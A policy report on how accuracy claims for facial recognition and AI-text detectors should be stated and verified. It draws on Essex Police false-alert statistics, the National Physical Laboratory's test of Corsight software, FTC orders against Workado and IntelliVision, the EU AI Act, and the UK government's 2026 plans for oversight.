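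In Essex, an alarm at 17 false alerts would be almost useless. The force should expect about one false alert in 570,000 scans, and even if the rate rose tenfold, the count would reach 17 less than 1% of the time. An alarm at four would catch a tenfold rise about 98% of the time, with about a 1% chance of a needless investigation, but it would catch a doubling only 10% of the time. To detect a doubling as reliably as in the first example, Essex would need about 6.5 million scans. Police scanned only 4.6 million faces across England and Wales in 2024, so forces that use the same version and settings would have to combine their counts.

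When false alerts are this rare, a force can also investigate each one. A single bad photograph can cause several false alerts, as one did at Rite Aid, and deleting that photograph may solve the problem without a new test.

A system can begin to miss more people without any rise in false alerts. A dirty lens could even lower the false-alert rate. After a false alert in October 2024, Essex Police re-ran the day's video against the same watchlist at a threshold of 40 instead of 55. The system flagged the same five people as on the day, one of them wrongly, and four more who appeared to be on the list, though the force could not be certain. If they were, the live system had found four listed people and missed at least four others. A force that wants to repeat this check has to do it soon after each deployment, before it deletes the video, which Essex does within 31 days.

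## What a complete accuracy statement contains and who can require one

Even an up-to-date figure is of little use to readers who cannot tell what it measures. To judge a false-match rate, or to estimate how many alerts will be wrong somewhere else, they need 11 pieces of information. The National Physical Laboratory's test of Corsight's live software supplies most of them:

| Item | What the laboratory published |
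|---|---|
| Which error | FPIR, with TPIR beside it |
| Denominator | 3,988 walks by 401 people, none of them on the list |
| Threshold | 55, with tables of results for five others |
| List size | 180,000 images, with calculated rates for 18,000 and 1,800 |
| Image conditions | Custody-style photographs taken the same day; street video on bright, sunny days |
| Software version | "Apollo 4", with no build number |
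| Test date | Video from July and August 2022, report from March 2026, no date for the test itself |
| Tester | The laboratory, on behalf of two national policing bodies |
| Results by group | Ethnicity, gender and age |
| Uncertainty | A standard error of 0.13 percentage points on an FPIR of 0.17% |
| Expected wrong matches at a stated base rate | Missing |

A councillor or a passer-by would find the missing line the most useful. The laboratory could not know who would walk past a particular camera, but it could have given examples, as a police force still can: "If a crowd of 100,000 includes 20 people from a list of 1,800, we expect about 20 alerts, about two of them wrong. If the crowd includes only two people from the list, we expect three or four alerts, about two of them wrong."

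The build number matters because a company can change its software without changing the product's name. A force that has "Apollo 4" cannot tell from the name alone whether its software is the version the laboratory tested.

To calculate the uncertainty, the laboratory worked out an error rate for each recruit and measured how much those rates varied, which allows for one person setting off several alerts. The true rate usually lies within about two standard errors of the measured one, which here gives a range from below zero to about 0.42%. Since a rate cannot be negative, there were too few errors for this rule of thumb to work well. The upper end is therefore only a rough guide and may be a little too low. For a list of 1,800, it is equivalent to about one in 24,000 instead of one in 57,000, and about four of the 22 alerts in the crowd with 20 listed people would then be wrong.

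The results by age show why a breakdown should go beyond ethnicity and gender. All seven false alerts at a threshold of 55 came from recruits aged 21 to 29. At a threshold of 40, where there were enough errors for a proper comparison, the FPIR was 5.5% for that age group and 0.9% for people aged 42 and over. So cameras outside a university would probably raise false alerts at a higher rate than the average.

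The breakdown covers only the people who walked past. As the laboratory points out, a false alert can also wrongly record people who are on the watchlist as having been there, so a complete statement would give their ethnicity, gender and age too.

### What the international standard adds

Most of these items correspond to requirements or guidance in ISO/IEC 19795, the international standard for testing biometric systems and reporting the results. The laboratory followed Part 1, which covers general principles, and Part 2, which covers technology and scenario evaluations. In a technology evaluation, testers run recorded images or video through the software. In a scenario evaluation, people use a complete system in a setting that imitates the real one.

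The laboratory carried out a technology evaluation, while the Cambridge team, which sent actors past working police cameras, did something closer to a scenario evaluation or a test in real use. Knowing this makes it less surprising that the laboratory found 89% of listed people and the Cambridge team 51%.

The laboratory also makes the conditions hard to leave out by writing the false-positive rate as FPIR(N, T), where N is the number of images on the list and T is the threshold. FPIR(180000, 55) is 0.17% and FPIR(1800, 55) is about 0.002%.

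Biometric testers also use a "rule of 30" to decide whether a test is large enough. After at least 30 errors, they can be 90% confident that the true rate is within 30% of the measured one, provided the errors are independent. The laboratory recorded seven false alerts at a threshold of 55, well short of 30. It recorded 48 at a threshold of 45, but they came from only 27 people, so that result is also slightly short if we count people instead of alerts.

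The number of comparisons is another source of uncertainty. The laboratory ran eight significance tests at a threshold of 40, four on TPIR and four on FPIR. If there were no real differences and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result would be 1 − 0.95^8, or 34%. The laboratory acknowledges this problem but did not correct for it. Chance could easily explain the difference in TPIR between ethnic groups (p = 0.043), but not the difference in FPIR (p < 0.001).

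A vendor that advertises a test "to ISO/IEC 19795" is describing the test method. The standard sets no pass mark, so a product could perform very badly in a test that fully complied with it.

### Workado's 98%

The same list applies to a system that doesn't analyze faces. Workado, an American company, sold a program that classifies text as written by a person or by AI. In advertising quoted in the FTC's complaint, the company claimed that the program "can predict with 98.3% accuracy whether your content is human or AI-generated". Elsewhere it rounded this to 98%.

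A claim that a program is right 98% of the time does not separate wrongly flagged articles from missed ones, a difference that matters to a writer accused of using AI. Suppose a publisher checks 1,000 articles, of which AI wrote 100. The program makes 20 mistakes. If it catches all 100 AI articles and wrongly flags 20 written by people, 17% of its flags are wrong. If it misses 20 AI articles and flags nothing else, none of its flags are wrong.

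The advertising also gave no threshold, version, test date, tester, breakdown or margin of error. It did describe the material, which corresponds to image conditions in the table. It listed ChatGPT, Claude, Bard and GPT-4 as sources of AI text, and said the program had been trained on blog posts, Wikipedia and essays. The FTC said this was misleading. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reports that Workado took the underlying model from Hugging Face, a public repository, rather than building or training it. The model had been trained only on academic writing, and the only AI text in its training data came from ChatGPT. Workado's customers mostly wanted to check marketing text.

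The FTC alleged that the model was right about 53% of the time on text of that kind. The 53% needs the same scrutiny as the 98%, because the FTC's two descriptions of it differ. The FTC's press release in April 2025 called it the accuracy rate on general-purpose content, which suggests a mixture of human and AI text. *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the FTC's formal notice of the settlement, describes it as the share of non-academic "AI-generated text" that the model classified correctly. On that reading it is a hit rate, like TPIR, and the number of wrongly flagged human writers is unknown, so the figure can't show whether the program did better than a coin toss.

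In the publisher's case, the program would catch 53 of the 100 AI articles. If it wrongly flagged one human article in 1,000, about one of its 54 flags would be wrong, and it would be a useful tool. If it wrongly flagged one in five, 180 of its 233 flags would be wrong. The 53% hit rate was enough for the FTC to contradict the advertisement, but a customer deciding whether to trust a flag also needs the false-match rate.

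Under the settlement, Workado can make claims about how well its detectors work only if the claims are not misleading and it has competent and reliable evidence for them. The evidence must be sufficient in "quantity, quality, and timeliness", so a good test of an old version might not be enough. The company must keep the evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement and report to the FTC on its compliance. The proposed order also required it to post a description of the evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. The FTC approved the final order by three votes to none in August 2025, and its announcement lists the other duties but not this one. None of the proposed order's nine provisions included a fine.

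The duty to post the evidence is the closest of these measures to a compulsory accuracy statement, but it would let Workado choose what to measure. *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, says that the standards for competent and reliable evidence about AI are still developing, but will probably require information about how the company trained and tested the model. A list like the one above would give companies and the FTC something more definite to work with.

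### IntelliVision and the limits of advertising law

The FTC had already applied the same reasoning to face recognition. In December 2024 it accused IntelliVision, a California company, of claiming without evidence that its software was among the most accurate on the market and had no gender or racial bias. The company also said it had trained the software on millions of faces. According to the FTC, it had used photographs of about 100,000 people and generated variations of those images with software.

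The FTC's final order, from January 2025, prohibits IntelliVision from misrepresenting its software's accuracy or how well it works for people of different genders, ethnicities and skin tones, and requires competent and reliable testing to support such claims. Any customer could have found reason to doubt the company's claims beforehand in NIST's published tests. The FTC noted that IntelliVision's algorithms were not among the 100 best in those tests as of December 2023. The tests also showed that the algorithms' error rates varied with sex and region of birth.

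Both orders punish companies for what they claimed. A vendor that publishes no figures runs much less risk of such an order, so this enforcement could lead some vendors to publish less instead of testing more. The FTC can also act when a company harms people by using a system carelessly, and in the Rite Aid case it treated the failure to test accuracy as part of the offence. But the FTC regulates businesses and has no comparable power to make a city's police force publish an error rate.

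### The European Union requires figures, mostly for the buyer

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to state the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover how well the system works for particular groups. The provider must keep technical documentation with dated and signed test reports, which the authorities can inspect. Systems that identify people at a distance, including live and retrospective facial recognition, count as high-risk, but one-to-one checks of a claimed identity, such as those at passport gates, generally do not.

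These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind. Buyers who plan to rely on them will need to check which date is in force.

The Act also creates a public database of high-risk systems, which is meant to include their instructions. But systems for the police and border agencies go into a section that only the authorities can read, and their providers do not have to submit the instructions. A police force would therefore receive an accuracy figure from its vendor, and anyone the force stopped would have to ask the force for it.

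Police who use retrospective systems must send the authorities annual reports on how they used them, but the Act does not specifically require the reports to say how many matches were wrong. It also does not prescribe FPIR or any other measure of accuracy. A vendor might try to satisfy it with a hit rate, and whether that is allowed will depend largely on the technical standards written to support the Act.

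### New York requires a policy

The NYPD's facial recognition policy shows what can happen when a disclosure law does not specify numbers. The department revised the policy in February 2026 to comply with Local Law 56 of 2025, which amended New York's surveillance law. The 12-page policy describes in detail how an investigator compares features such as ears, scars and hairlines, colleagues check the result and a supervisor approves it.

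Of the 11 items, the policy supplies only a general reference to the tester, NIST. A section on unequal effects acknowledges that some studies have found differences in accuracy between groups. It concludes, without giving a supporting figure, that because of the department's safeguards "any theoretical risks of facial recognition are effectively mitigated".

The law still has some value because the policy publicly commits the department to finding other evidence before an arrest, and defence lawyers can hold it to that. The city's inspector general can check whether officers follow the policy, although the department has rejected most of that office's earlier recommendations. A requirement to publish the number of searches, leads and arrests, and how many leads were later found to be wrong, would have been harder to satisfy with general assurances.

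### Audits by the UK's data protection regulator

An auditor can ask for records that the public never sees. In August 2026 the ICO published the results of audits at five police forces in England and Wales. Winson's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* reports that the ICO made 107 recommendations and that the forces accepted all of them at least in part. The regulator found compliance "inconsistent overall" and wanted improvement in five areas. One was checking that systems are accurate and reducing the risk of bias, and another was keeping clear records of what personal information the forces use and where it comes from.

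That is useful evidence that forces have not been checking accuracy well enough, and it probably led to more change than a critical newspaper article would. It did not give the public an error rate for any of the five forces. The ICO intends the recommendations to guide every force and is working with the National Police Chiefs' Council to spread them, but most forces in England and Wales have not had such an audit.

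The audits have also revealed facts that a force had not announced, including the pause in Essex. But an auditor has to know what to ask for. The ICO learned belatedly of the bias in the Police National Database's software and had to ask the government for urgent clarification, according to *UK reconsiders facial-recognition regulatory regime after evidence of bias* (Figueiredo, 2025). If every test report had to be sent to the regulator, auditors would not have to guess which reports exist.

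### Freedom-of-information requests and court cases

Anyone can make a freedom-of-information request, and Greater Manchester answered one in two days. British law gives access only to information that a public body already holds, so a force does not have to carry out a test or work out who was right about an old lead. A force can also refuse a request that would take too long to answer, or claim an exemption for law enforcement or commercial interests, though the requester can appeal to the ICO.

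Asking for a document is therefore usually better than asking for a rate. A request for "the most recent accuracy test of the software in use, and the current threshold and watchlist size" could produce most of the 11 items at once. A reply that the force holds no such test is also informative. The NYPD's policy confirms that the public can request information about facial recognition under New York state law, but it leaves the department to assess each request.

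A court can demand much more. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a robbery case in New Jersey, the police got a lead from a facial recognition search by the NYPD. The defence asked for the name and version of the software, its error rates, the list of candidates and the changes the analyst had made to the picture. The trial judge refused, but an appeal court ruled that the defendant was entitled to the information because he needed it to challenge how the police had identified him.

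Few defendants will get that far. They first have to learn that the police used facial recognition. NYPD policy is to give relevant results to the prosecutor, who passes them to the defence as the law requires, but the Legal Aid Society has alleged that some searches were not documented. Defendants who plead guilty early may never see the material, and those who do may have no right to publish it. Someone the police questioned and released has no criminal case in which to ask.

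Civil claims can help reveal whether a system has been properly tested. The *Bridges* case established that South Wales Police had never checked its facial recognition software for bias. But this required a claimant who was prepared to go to the Court of Appeal over a system that had already been in use for years.

### Contracts, and buyers too small to test

Before signing a contract, a customer can ask for any of the 11 items and insist on the right to publish them, without needing a new law or a court order. A large police force can refuse to buy from a vendor that will not agree. A corner shop has little bargaining power and cannot recruit 401 people to walk past its cameras, so a rule requiring every owner to test its system would either be ignored or drive small buyers out of the market.

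The laboratory's TPIR had a standard error of 0.9 percentage points with 401 people. In a test with 20 people, the standard error would be about 4.5 times larger (the square root of 401 ÷ 20), or four points. A shop that asked 20 employees to walk past the camera ten times each could therefore easily tell a system that finds 89% of listed people from one that finds 51%.

Such a small test would show almost nothing about false alerts, as was true of Essex Police's own test in 2024. The objection is therefore right about false alerts, the error that matters most to other customers.

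The vendor is much better placed to measure the false-match rate. A company that supplies hundreds of shops can combine their alerts, and it can pay for one independent test of each version and give the report to every customer. Each shop would then have to supply only its own threshold, list size and record of alerts that turned out to be wrong. Most of the cost would fall on companies that can spread it over many sales. Small police forces can share a test in the same way, as the national policing bodies arranged for Corsight's software.

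A shared test cannot cover a badly placed camera or a blurred photograph from an employee's phone. A small owner can check for these problems by watching for any image that sets off far more alerts than the others, which Rite Aid did not do.

### Gaming and misreading

Some people in policing and the industry may reasonably worry that published figures will mislead. A vendor could submit its best version for testing and sell another. If it obtained the test material in advance, it could adjust the software to do well on those faces. That risk grows as the laboratory reuses the recruits it filmed in 2022. A police force that wants fewer false alerts can raise the threshold until the system finds hardly anyone.

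Most of these tricks can be detected from a complete statement. A higher threshold lowers the TPIR, and a different version has a different build number. Testers can guard against tuning by keeping their images secret, as NIST does, and replacing them from time to time. A force that counts doubtful alerts as correct is harder to detect, because its statement would look the same. An outside auditor would have to check a sample of the alerts.

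Misreading is common, and not only among opponents of the technology. Policing Insight writes that the system tested for searches of UK police databases "returns the correct identity in 99% of cases". That can be true only of people who are on file, because the database holds no correct identity for anyone else. The article then compares this figure with standard tests in which people misjudge up to 32.5% or 34% of face pairs. This compares a computer's misses in one task with all of a person's mistakes in another, so it cannot show how much better the computer is.

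Campaigners' figures need the same care. According to Biometric Update, Big Brother Watch has heard from 21 people whom shops' systems had either matched to somebody else or wrongly included on a watchlist. Only the first mistake is a false match. Readers also can't turn 21 into a rate without knowing how many people the cameras scanned.

These examples support publishing complete figures more than they support secrecy. When a system has no official false-match rate, people borrow one from another product or another decade, as POST did with its 9.3%. But 11 items are too many for most readers, and a police force that printed them all in small type would explain little. It would do better to begin with the expected number of right and wrong alerts in a typical crowd, and put the rest in a table underneath for anyone who wants to check.

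### The British government's plan

In June 2026 a member of Parliament asked how the government monitored compliance with the law on facial recognition. Jones (2026) replied in *Biometrics* that the government had issued no specific guidance on the ethical use of surveillance technologies, and that police had to follow existing laws on data protection, equality and human rights. A consultation on new laws had closed in February. The Home Office had promised in *Law enforcement use of biometrics facial recognition* (2025) to respond within 12 weeks, but the response took nearly nine months.

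The response came on 4 November 2026. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) proposes a law that would give the police and other public bodies specific powers and obligations. A new independent body would take over the work of existing watchdogs, check compliance and enforce standards. The Home Office says this body could, in extreme cases, ask a court for an injunction to stop a force from using the technology. The police would have to follow a legal code of practice, and businesses would have a separate one.

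The government also promises that independent testers will check police systems for bias by age, gender and race. According to the response, systems should be properly evaluated and kept under review (EconoTimes, *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details*, 2026). These would be improvements, because each force now largely decides for itself what evidence it needs.

The government's announcement does not commit anyone to publishing error rates or set a good example itself. It reports 173 arrests from the fixed cameras in Croydon and 86 registered sex offenders stopped at the Notting Hill Carnival, seven of whom the police arrested, but gives no number of false alerts for either. It describes the replacement software for retrospective searches as "highly accurate and without bias" but gives no threshold, list size or margin of error. The laboratory's result for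 that software was excellent, but a test with 401 people cannot establish that it has no bias.

William Webster, the commissioner whose office the new body would absorb, supports the plan but says it lacks detail. In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asks who will judge whether each technology works, how national standards will emerge and whether the new body will have enough money and expertise. At recent live deployments, he has seen differences in practice between forces. Common standards would make the forces' figures easier to compare only if the forces also had to record and publish the same things.

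The government intends to consult the new body when it writes the police code, so there is still time to include such a duty. The duty would also make the power to seek an injunction more useful. A judge can decide much more easily whether a force has broken a rule if the code sets a maximum FPIR at the force's own threshold and list size and requires the force to publish its counts. Webster expects more detail when the Police Reform Bill reaches Parliament.
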